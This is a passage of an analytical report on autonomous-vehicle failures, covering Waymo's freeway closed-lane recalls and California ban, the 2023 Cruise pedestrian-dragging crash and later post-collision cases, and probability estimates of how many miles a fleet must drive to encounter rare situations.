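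An instruction to stop should outlast a brief loss of sight, but it cannot last forever. Suppose an officer holds each line of cars for 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to release it at any moment. The probability that the order is still in force *t* seconds after the car loses sight of the officer is

*P*(*t*) = exp(−*t* / 30)

Three seconds after a truck hides the officer, the probability that the officer's order still applies is about 90%, so a car that drives off immediately will usually be disobeying. After 30 seconds the probability is 37%. If moving too early is 50 times as bad as waiting too long, the car should wait for almost two minutes, which would be infuriating if the officer had already left. A better-designed car would look for other evidence while it waits, such as whether neighboring cars have begun to move, and ask remote assistance if it finds none.

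More recordings of officers could help the software recognise gestures, uniforms and the usual length of a stop. But they would help little if the system could not retain an order once the officer was out of sight. Waymo has not said whether its update added that ability or changed something else.

Officers can also take over a road without hand signals. On November 6, the day Waymo finished that update, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway south of San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car that approached the stopped line, edged toward a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. California barred Waymo from its freeways later that month, mainly over construction zones.

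In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being confused by a similar maneuver, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. Hogan had never heard of it but stayed behind the patrol car, assuming that an officer driving like that did not want to be overtaken. A driverless car could do the same without being prepared for this specific maneuver if its developers had given it a general rule, such as never passing a police car that is blocking the way with its lights on. The rule would need exceptions, because officers also park with their lights on and expect traffic to go around them.

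### When the law gives no answer

Some of Hogan's questions about hand signals have legal answers that are hard to apply. A passerby who waves a car through a red light usually has no authority to do so, while a road worker with a stop sign often does. Better recognition would help the car tell them apart. An officer may also send a car toward a freeway it is not allowed to use because the road is outside its operational design domain. The law is clear in that case, but the company has to decide in advance what the car should do.

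In other situations there is no right answer to look up. Drivers at a junction with broken lights often settle the order with nods and waves. When two drivers meet on a street too narrow for both, they work out who will back up. A car could learn the local habits from recordings of human drivers, and that may be enough if everyone shares those habits.

None of the recalls over school buses or hand signals is a case of this kind, perhaps partly because of how failures become public. A company files a recall when its product has a safety defect, which is easier to establish when the car has broken a rule. A car that waits too long at a junction with broken lights, or goes ahead when another driver expected it to wait, may not have broken any rule, and there may be no school bus camera to record what it did. Benchmarks can also leave these cases out, as *ExceptionDrive* does.

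## Why did robotaxis keep driving into closed freeway lanes?

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026. The company said the first 13 entries happened because its cars either failed to recognise a construction zone or prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. A software update in June addressed both faults, but cars entered closed lanes again in October and November, and California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The causes of the October and November entries are less clear.

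### Six cars in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area

Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The first incident listed in the company's recall report to NHTSA (26E035) occurred on April 11, 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more incidents of the same kind followed on April 19.

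A Waymo safety committee began reviewing these events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. The recall report does not specify which cities the restriction covered or when it ended.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a neighboring lane and entered an active construction area. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, recalled that the trouble began near where "the lanes were kind of all merging", according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. None of the 13 spring entries led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

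| Dates in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars dealt with closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 | Withdrew from freeways nationwide |

Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, as the two that hit the towed pickup did, so the 24 entries were not independent. If each day's cars entered the same closure, which Waymo has not confirmed, warning the fleet after the first entry each day might have kept most of the later cars out.

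### Recognising a closure

The cones, signs and painted lines that mark a closed freeway lane are all common, but a system can detect every one of them without recognizing that together they mean the lane is closed.

The spacing of the cones makes this harder. US roadwork guidance allows cones along a closed lane to be up to twice as many feet apart as the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway that is 130 feet, or about 40 meters, while a car is less than 5 meters long. An occupancy grid would correctly mark most of that gap as empty. Human drivers stay out of the lane because they know they aren't supposed to cross the line the cones form.

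The car's map may also make this mistake more likely, because a closed lane still appears on it with the correct width and direction of travel. To stay out of the lane, the software has to give more weight to a few temporary objects than to a detailed and usually reliable map.

This first fault is therefore an unusual configuration, because the system has categories for the parts but misses what they mean together. The Phoenix entries are harder to classify because Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. The sign was a novel object if the system had no category for it, but the fault was an unusual configuration if the system could read the sign and did not connect it to the ramp.

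Crews routinely close freeway lanes, often at night, so closures are common on the road even though they are called unusual here. Any company that carries passengers on freeways should expect to encounter them.

### Putting another hazard first

The second fault can occur even when the car knows that the lane is closed. Suppose a car is in an open lane next to a closed one, and another vehicle starts merging into its path. Let *h* be the probability of a collision if the car stays where it is, and *H* the harm from that collision. Let *c* be the probability that the neighboring lane is closed, and *C* the harm the planner assigns to entering a closed lane. The car moves over when

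*h* × *H* > *c* × *C*

Suppose *h* is 10% and *H* is 100, so the left side is 10, and *C* is 20. If the car estimates a 10% chance that the lane is closed, the right side is 2 and the car enters. At 90%, the right side is 18 and the car stays out. But if the developers had set *C* at 5, the right side could never exceed 5, so the car would enter even if it estimated a 100% chance of a closure.

The numbers are invented. Waymo has not identified the "other freeway hazards" its cars were avoiding, but Slade's description of a merge suggests that nearby traffic was one of them. When traffic squeezes together beside a closure, the coned-off lane may be the emptiest part of the road, so software that gives the most weight to open space could favor it.

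A fault in priorities belongs under rule ambiguity only in a limited sense, as with the school-bus fault, because the law was clear in both cases but the software gave more weight to another goal. Here, though, a strict ranking of goals would be a poor remedy. A driver about to be hit by a truck should swerve through the cones if the lane beyond them is empty, so the software has to compare the danger of entering the closed lane with the danger of staying out of it each time.

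A car that misses a construction zone and one that recognises it but enters anyway look the same from outside, because both drive between the cones. Waymo joined the two faults with "and/or" when it described the seven Bay Area entries, and it left the report's field for the cause blank. Each entry may have involved either fault or some of both. The single recall covers both kinds of failure, and the public record does not show how many entries belong to each.

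### What the June remedy changed

Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the only ones that could then drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The company stressed that it had restricted its freeway service voluntarily, in a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

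The version of the report filed on June 17 promised improvements without describing them in any detail. An amended version from July 2 is more specific:

- The software became better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gave construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slowed down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone.
- It responded better to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in such a zone.
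- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and make entry less likely.
- Remote assistance staff could do more to help a car that had entered one.

The first two changes correspond to the two faults. Several of the others assume that some cars will still enter closed lanes. This is a sensible precaution because speed determines the danger to workers. With its brakes fully on, a car needs about 60 meters to stop from 65 mph and about 9 meters from 25 mph.

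If Waymo knows in advance that a ramp will be closed, it can also route its cars elsewhere, so they don't need to read the sign. This works only if the closure schedule is accurate and the road crew keeps to it.

Waymo began installing the new software on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25. By June 29 every car that could drive without a person had the update.

### Eleven more entries

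The second series led Waymo to file another recall, 26E086, on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), eight incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, involving both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On November 6, Waymo finished its update for officers' hand signals at intersections and also changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had coned off for construction.

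These entries show that the June remedy did not reliably keep cars out of closed lanes. They don't show that either of its two main changes failed, because the cause may have been different. Several explanations fit the public facts:

- The software may have recognised most construction zones after June but still missed certain layouts.
- It may have recognised construction zones but not other closures. The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November one concerns closed lanes in general, and a lane can also be closed because of a crash or debris.
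- A later software release may have undone part of the improvement, much as the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault.

The sixth-generation cars were not part of the June recall, but they were involved in the fall incidents. This makes it less likely that one generation's sensors caused the problem, and more likely that the cause is something the two generations share, such as planning software or the information they receive about closures.

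Wilkins also quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The description mentions recognition but no competing hazard, so the change in priorities may have worked. However, a few words are weak evidence about a mechanism, and Wilkins attributes them to California's regulator while linking them to the recall report.

Claims Journal reports that, according to Waymo's summary, a car could enter a closed lane "and continue driving" in it. Continuing is a second mistake and in some ways harder to correct, because a car that detects it is behind the cones has to stop near workers, carry on slowly, or cross back into fast traffic. The June update included an instruction to slow down, but no public account gives the cars' speeds in the fall.

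Waymo's cars made 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the fall, but these counts don't show how much the remedy helped without the number of closures the cars encountered, or at least their freeway mileage. Waymo has published neither. The period without listed entries, from late June to the end of September, is just as hard to interpret. The remedy may have worked well at first, or the cars may have driven few freeway miles while service was resuming.

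More driving data could help the cars recognize closures, particularly at night, on curves and near merges. It would help less with setting the cars' priorities, because developers have to decide how much danger to workers is acceptable to avoid a collision in the next lane. For a planned closure, a timely message from the road authority would help more than any number of recordings. Waymo already had sensor data from 13 failures when it wrote the June update, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation, though its engineers may have seen only a few layouts because the failures happened on a few days.

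### The traffic break and the freeway ban

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways. The order restricts Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working.

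The DMV pointed to three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Associated Press gives the date as November 5, but the recall report lists a group of three on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame entry in the previous week, which would fit the later date. The sources may be describing two groups of cars, or disagreeing about the date of one.

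The other incident involved a traffic break, in which the Highway Patrol holds back traffic, rather than cones. On November 6, a Waymo car tried to get past one on Interstate 280. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder, according to Rivers. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

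A traffic break leaves an open road beyond the patrol cars, with no signs or barriers. The car had to recognise that the officers had taken control of every lane, including the empty ones. This is a case of transferred authority, a form of rule ambiguity, and better detection of construction zones would not have enabled the car to recognise it. Waymo's June update improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but the company described that improvement as applying when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

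Waymo then withdrew from freeways across the country, though the DMV has authority only within its own state. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). As it had done after the San Antonio flood, the company narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on the software. Its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets.

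Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports, while the DMV saw a recurring problem that earlier restrictions and corrections had failed to stop. Both descriptions could be accurate. Waymo's cars may pass nearly every closure correctly and still enter closed lanes too often for the people working there. Settling this would require knowing the share of closures that the cars entered.

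Waymo also emphasised that there had been no collisions or injuries, which appears to be true of all 24 entries. This is reassuring, but 24 is a small number. If *r* is the chance that an entry leads to a collision, the chance of 24 independent entries without one is

(1 − *r*)²⁴

With *r* at 12%, this comes to about 5%, so even if roughly one in eight entries led to a collision, we would still see a record this clean about one time in 20. Many of the entries happened together, which makes the record weaker evidence than the formula implies. The real risk may be far lower, but a collision at freeway speed with a person on foot would probably be fatal.

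The DMV's ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. On November 30, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a fix and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways. Waymo still tests there with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can keep a car out of a closed lane while the software's mistake is recorded.

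## What can go wrong after a collision?

After a driverless car hits someone, its software has to select whether the car stays still or moves, and it may be unable to detect the person. On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove forward with her trapped underneath. The software had registered a side impact, and its response to side impacts was to move the car out of traffic. In 2025, a Zoox robotaxi also moved off after losing track of a person lying beside it, but it did not touch the person as it moved.

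### The Cruise crash, second by second

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with many engineering details blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines their timelines and advises readers to assume that both reports show the company in the best possible light.

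At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the curb. When the light turned green, both cars headed straight across the junction. A pedestrian then began to cross the road on the far side, against a "don't walk" signal. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
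|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the pedestrian and begins tracking her | Slowing for the red light |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her | 17.6 mph |
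| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 meters ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her | Rising to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car | Not published |
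| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop | Not published |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

She survived with serious injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

The Cruise car kept speeding up during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane. Its prediction software, a deep-learning model, correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. Koopman argues that the acceleration was still unwise and possibly unlawful, because California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. A slower car would also have had more time to react to what happened next.

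The Cruise car's software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the software predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But the planning software compared each of those paths only with the Cruise car's own.

Checking whether other road users will collide with each other takes more computation. With 20 of them nearby, the planner has 20 paths to compare with its own but 190 pairs to compare among the rest. A modern computer could handle that number. False alarms are the harder problem, since cars and pedestrians come close to each other at every crosswalk and hardly ever collide. A mild response, such as not accelerating further, would limit the disruption from each false alarm.

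One of the Cruise car's cameras captured the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, so the car no longer had to predict that collision. She went over the Nissan's hood and onto its roof while the Nissan swerved left and then back to the right. During those seconds the software tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. As in Tempe, the system lost information about a person it had been tracking.

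The car finally braked because it detected something in front of it, without determining what the object was. Cruise had designed it to assume that an unidentified object might be a person. The design worked as intended, but the car braked too late to slow by more than 0.5 mph before impact.

Exponent calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the car would have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact. That was the moment she landed in the lane. Koopman is therefore right that immediate braking would have prevented contact, but only if the software had needed no time to detect that she had landed.

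A slightly later response would still have helped. If a car brakes *τ* seconds after the last moment at which it could have stopped in time, it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of about

*u* = √(2 × *a* × *v* × *τ*)

where *v* is its speed before braking and *a* its deceleration. Taking *v* as 8.2 meters per second and *a* as 7 meters per second squared, a delay of a tenth of a second gives an impact at about 8 mph, and two tenths gives about 11 mph. The Cruise car sent its command 0.53 seconds after she landed.

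The better opportunity came earlier, in the 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment for effective braking, which is a long time for a computer. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figure of 0.78 seconds, unless the explanation is in the redacted pages.

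Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. People take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from that speed takes just over another second. Together these exceed the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, but braking also delays the car's arrival. A driver who responded in 2 seconds would have started braking about 7.5 meters from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 5 meters. A driver who took 3 seconds would have hit her before braking. The quickest drivers might therefore have avoided her if they had noticed the collision in the next lane.

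Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the pedestrian. The police found that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Quinn Emanuel's statement is true, but it doesn't show that the Cruise car couldn't have avoided hitting her. A crash can have several necessary causes, and the Cruise car's slow response was probably one of them. Koopman argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, so a driverless car has to respond to them reasonably whoever is to blame.

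### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car's software, not the Nissan's driver, determined what the car did after it stopped. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software's collision detection subsystem chose the response to a crash based on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The car would stay where it was after some collisions and pull over after many others.

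The subsystem correctly detected the collision. To work out which part of the car was hit, it looked up where the tracking software had last placed the pedestrian. That track wrongly put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the subsystem recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact it was to stop in the outermost lane.

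The track was wrong partly because the car's own body blocked its lidar. Exponent found that just before impact, the relevant lidars had a view only of the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. As an illustration, suppose a lidar is 2 meters above the ground and 2 meters behind the front edge of a hood that is 1 meter high. Its lowest unobstructed beam reaches the ground 2 meters ahead of the bumper, so somebody lying closer than that can be partly or wholly hidden. At 18.6 mph, a car covers those 2 meters in about a quarter of a second.

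Accounts of her position differ. Exponent describes her as face down on the road when the car reached her, while a member of Cruise's remote staff recalled her being "flung onto" its hood. Koopman infers that at least part of her body was on the hood before the car ran over her.

The error concerned the pedestrian's location. Labeling her a "pedestrian" would not have changed the response, because the subsystem treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging.

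An error in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane for motor vehicles, with a bicycle lane between it and the curb, so it had no need to move even after a side impact. But the map mislabeled the outer edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a proper stopping place. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would have stayed still if the software had located the impact correctly, and probably also if the map had been correct.

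One of the car's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion so strongly that a wheel slipped, and the left rear wheel then turned by a different amount from the others. The car stopped because the software treated this mismatch as a vehicle fault and entered what Cruise called a degraded state, not because it had identified a person.

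Without that wheel mismatch, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for somewhere to pull over. Koopman adds that the final stop, which Exponent called immediate, was gradual. The car took three seconds to stop after the software detected the mismatch.

Exponent found no failed sensor, broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Apart from the mapping error, the components worked largely as Cruise had designed them, but the design did not account for a person underneath the car.

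### What was rare about each part?

Cruise staff regarded the first impact as too strange to prepare for. Koopman quotes them calling the case "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In one internal comment, they said it would be unreasonable to expect the other vehicle to hit the pedestrian and throw her over that car into Cruise's lane.

The exact sequence was certainly rare, but pedestrians stranded in the middle of a road are common in cities, and drivers do sometimes hit people in neighboring lanes. Parts of the sequence have also happened again near driverless cars. In Los Angeles on July 26, 2026, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and ran into a Waymo car, according to ABC7's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Waymo car's automated driving system was engaged,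 and two of its riders reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

A crash in Dallas less than two weeks later was even more like the one in San Francisco. Police told CBS News that a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The man died. Neither crash is evidence that Waymo's software drove badly, but after both, a developer can hardly call it unrealistic that a collision between other people could send a person or vehicle into its car's path.

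The first impact may not count as a software failure, but if it does, it is an unusual configuration under the definitions used here. The system had categories for the Nissan and the pedestrian and had tracked both, but it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might throw the pedestrian into the driverless car's path.

The dragging was rare in a different sense. Driverless cars seldom hit pedestrians, as the five such collisions in Cruise's records for NHTSA suggest, but a pedestrian who is hit usually falls close to the car. Just after hitting someone, a car is therefore likely to encounter a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground," as Cruise described it in its recall, even though such encounters are extremely rare per mile driven.

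Confusing these two probabilities leads to bad decisions. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That estimate is useful for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road, but it doesn't help a car that has already hit somebody determine where the person is now.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how the cars detected people near or under them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless service on October 26, more than three weeks after the crash and two days after California suspended its permits.

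### Stopping or pulling over

Cruise intended the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the car was already stable and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It then moved again to reach a better state, and that movement caused further injury.

Pulling over after a collision is often right. If another car scrapes a robotaxi on a freeway, staying in the lane risks a second, worse crash. A car that stops on a railroad crossing or in front of a fire station has to move even if it is damaged. Stopping in the road also causes trouble when there has been no crash. In Wuhan, a malfunction left at least a hundred robotaxis standing in traffic, according to *Mass robotaxi malfunction halts traffic in Chinese city*, a copy of a BBC report. One video appeared to show a resulting highway collision, though police said nobody was injured.

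Before the crash, San Francisco had complained repeatedly about Cruise's cars blocking streets and fire crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, the pullover rule was a reasonable answer to a common problem, but Cruise's engineers then applied it to a much rarer and more dangerous one.

After a collision, a car can wait a few seconds to find out more before deciding whether to move. Suppose a car standing in a city lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute of being hit by another vehicle, or 1 in 6,000 over 10 seconds. If only one pedestrian collision in 100 left somebody under the car, moving at once would be 60 times as likely to run over a person as waiting 10 seconds would be to cause a second crash. On a fast, dark road, waiting is much riskier, and the car may have to act on less certain information.

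Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman it had hit. One of them recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". If the software had waited those few seconds for them, they could have kept the car still.

Remote staff do not fully solve the problem, as the wrong reply about the school bus in Austin shows. Cruise's staff first recorded the San Francisco crash as a "minor collision", though one of them had seen and heard the car hit the pedestrian. There is also no sign that Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact, and when rescuers arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

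Koopman's minimum standard is that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it. A car with no sensors under its floor can rarely do this by itself, so in practice it would have to stay still after nearly every collision with a person until somebody has checked.

### Why the usual evidence fails after a crash

After a collision, a person may be in one of the few places a driverless car's sensors don't cover. The car therefore can't treat an empty view as good evidence of an empty road, as it can in normal driving.

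Suppose that, given the impact, the odds are 9 to 1 that somebody is lying against or under the car. Suppose also that the sensors would miss such a person 90% of the time. If they then detect nobody, the odds become

9 × 0.9 = 8.1

The probability that somebody is there is still 89%. If a car's software treats a person as gone because the sensors no longer detect them, it is treating a blind spot as empty space. Engineers have to build in the assumption that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, along with a rule for how long that assumption should last.

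Other kinds of evidence also become less reliable. Prediction software is designed for pedestrians who walk and cars that follow lanes, but after an impact, people and vehicles move wherever the collision pushes them. A crash can also knock a camera or lidar out of alignment. The car estimates its own movement partly from how fast its wheels turn, and in San Francisco a trapped person changed the wheel speeds. The software could attribute the mismatched speeds to a fault in the car, but not to a person.

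An attentive human driver in the same position would also have a poor view and couldn't see under the car. Exponent concluded that such a driver would still have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driverless car has no driver to get out and look, so it needs a substitute, such as a camera underneath, a remote agent or somebody on the street.

More ordinary driving would have added little of the missing evidence, because a fleet records very few collisions with pedestrians however far it drives. Engineers can stage such collisions with dummies or simulate them. They can also program the car to stay still when it loses track of somebody it may have hit, a rule that requires no recordings of people trapped under cars.

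### The remedy and the disclosure

In November 2023, Cruise filed recall 23E086, which covered 950 systems running software released over the previous two years. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, and Cruise stated that a car with the new software would have stayed still in the October crash.

Cruise did not explain how its update worked. It may have found a better way to locate the impact, or made the car stay put whenever the location was uncertain. Only the first approach depends on the sensors working well during a collision. Cruise also did not say in the recall report whether it had corrected the map or changed how the software responded to seeing legs beside the car. It installed the update first on test cars with people at the wheel and promised to update the driverless fleet before resuming service. By January 2025, when NHTSA closed its investigation,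 the company had shut down and none of its systems were on public roads.

Cruise's permits had been suspended largely because of what it told people about the crash. By the morning of October 3, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging, but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after its senior staff knew this was false. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which appeared only in the third, on November 2. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and found no proof that anybody had meant to mislead them, but it interviewed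 only Cruise's employees and contractors. Without the complete video, the official record might have contained only the first impact, for which another driver was mainly to blame.

### Later crashes and current practice

Zoox later had the same problem as Cruise. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into an empty, stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move. It did not touch the rider, whose injuries from the collision were minor. It completed its turn before stopping, according to a company statement in heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*.

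In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that a vehicle stationary or moving at less than half a meter per second might stop detecting a person lying in certain places beside it, and then drive off. The recall covered 270 systems. Zoox suspended its driverless service on the day of the crash and resumed it after updating every vehicle in use by May 21. The update improved tracking and made the robotaxi less likely to move when a vulnerable person was nearby.

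Zoox's vehicles also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, which the company gave as one reason the fault was not dangerous at higher speeds. But the robotaxi still moved after the May collision. Zoox did not say whether the system had missed the collision or had raised an alert that nobody could act on in time. An alert protects a person on the ground only if the vehicle stays still until someone responds.

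Cruise's software got the pedestrian's location wrong, while Zoox's stopped detecting the rider. Both vehicles moved because their software no longer had an accurate record of a person the vehicle had just been in contact with. Cruise had published Exponent's analysis more than a year before the Zoox crash.

On December 6, 2025, a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Hello hit two people near a crossing in Zhuzhou. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) describes a video of residents and police trying to lift the car off one of them. The city suspended the service, and police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baidu Apollo RT6* page. It is not publicly known whether the car moved after the impact, so the case can't yet be classed with Cruise's.

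Waymo's response to a crash in January 2026 came closer to what Koopman had recommended. An empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl who ran out from between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote assistance agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. The girl had minor injuries.

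Waymo's crash was an easier case than Cruise's because the child got up and walked to the curb, where the car's sensors could detect her again. The car stayed still after the frontal impact, but the crash doesn't show what it would have done if she had been lying underneath. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Most of the investigation concerns whether the car was driving cautiously enough near a school, but according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), it will also cover Waymo's response after the impact.

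## How many miles must a fleet drive before it meets a rare case?

To be 95% sure of meeting a rare case, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between encounters. If a case comes up once every 100 million miles on average, the fleet needs about 300 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of June 2026. Meeting every rare case is harder because there may be thousands of them, so a company can fix every one its cars have met and still leave much of the risk in place.

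### Meeting a case for the first time

Suppose a case comes up once every *r* miles on average, with the same small chance on each mile. The probability that a fleet meets it at least once in *m* miles is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*m* / *r*)

The formula subtracts the chance of never meeting the case from 1. The chance of missing it on one mile is 1 − 1/*r*, so the chance of missing it over *m* miles is (1 − 1/*r*)ᵐ, which is very close to exp(−*m* / *r*) when *r* is large.

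Cruise reached its estimate for the dragging fault, once every 10 million to 100 million miles, after a three-week review of past driving data and simulations. The review took so long partly because the circumstances were so rare. The two ends of the range give very different chances of finding the fault by driving:

| Miles driven | Chance of meeting it, if once per 10 million miles | Chance of meeting it, if once per 100 million miles |
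|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| 30 million | 95% | 26% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 million | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A fleet that drives exactly the average distance between encounters still has a 37% chance of having missed the case.

Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,700 years to cover 100 million miles. Waymo has said its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 100 million miles in about 25 weeks and 300 million in about a year and a half.

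Those times apply only if the cars run the same software throughout, and a company that updates its software often may never drive 300 million miles on one version. The miles also have to include the relevant conditions, because freeway driving doesn't show how a car behaves beside a pole in an alley.

An engineer may need to meet a case only once to study the recording and write a rule, but a model that learns from examples may need many more. If it needs 100, the fleet has to drive about 100 times *r*, which is 1 billion to 10 billion miles across Cruise's range. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about 5 to 48 years. In Cruise's case, each example would also be a collision that could seriously injure somebody, so no company could reasonably wait for them.

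### A thousand rare cases

The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common. To find how often a fleet meets any of them, add up their rates:

1 / *R* = 1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃ + …

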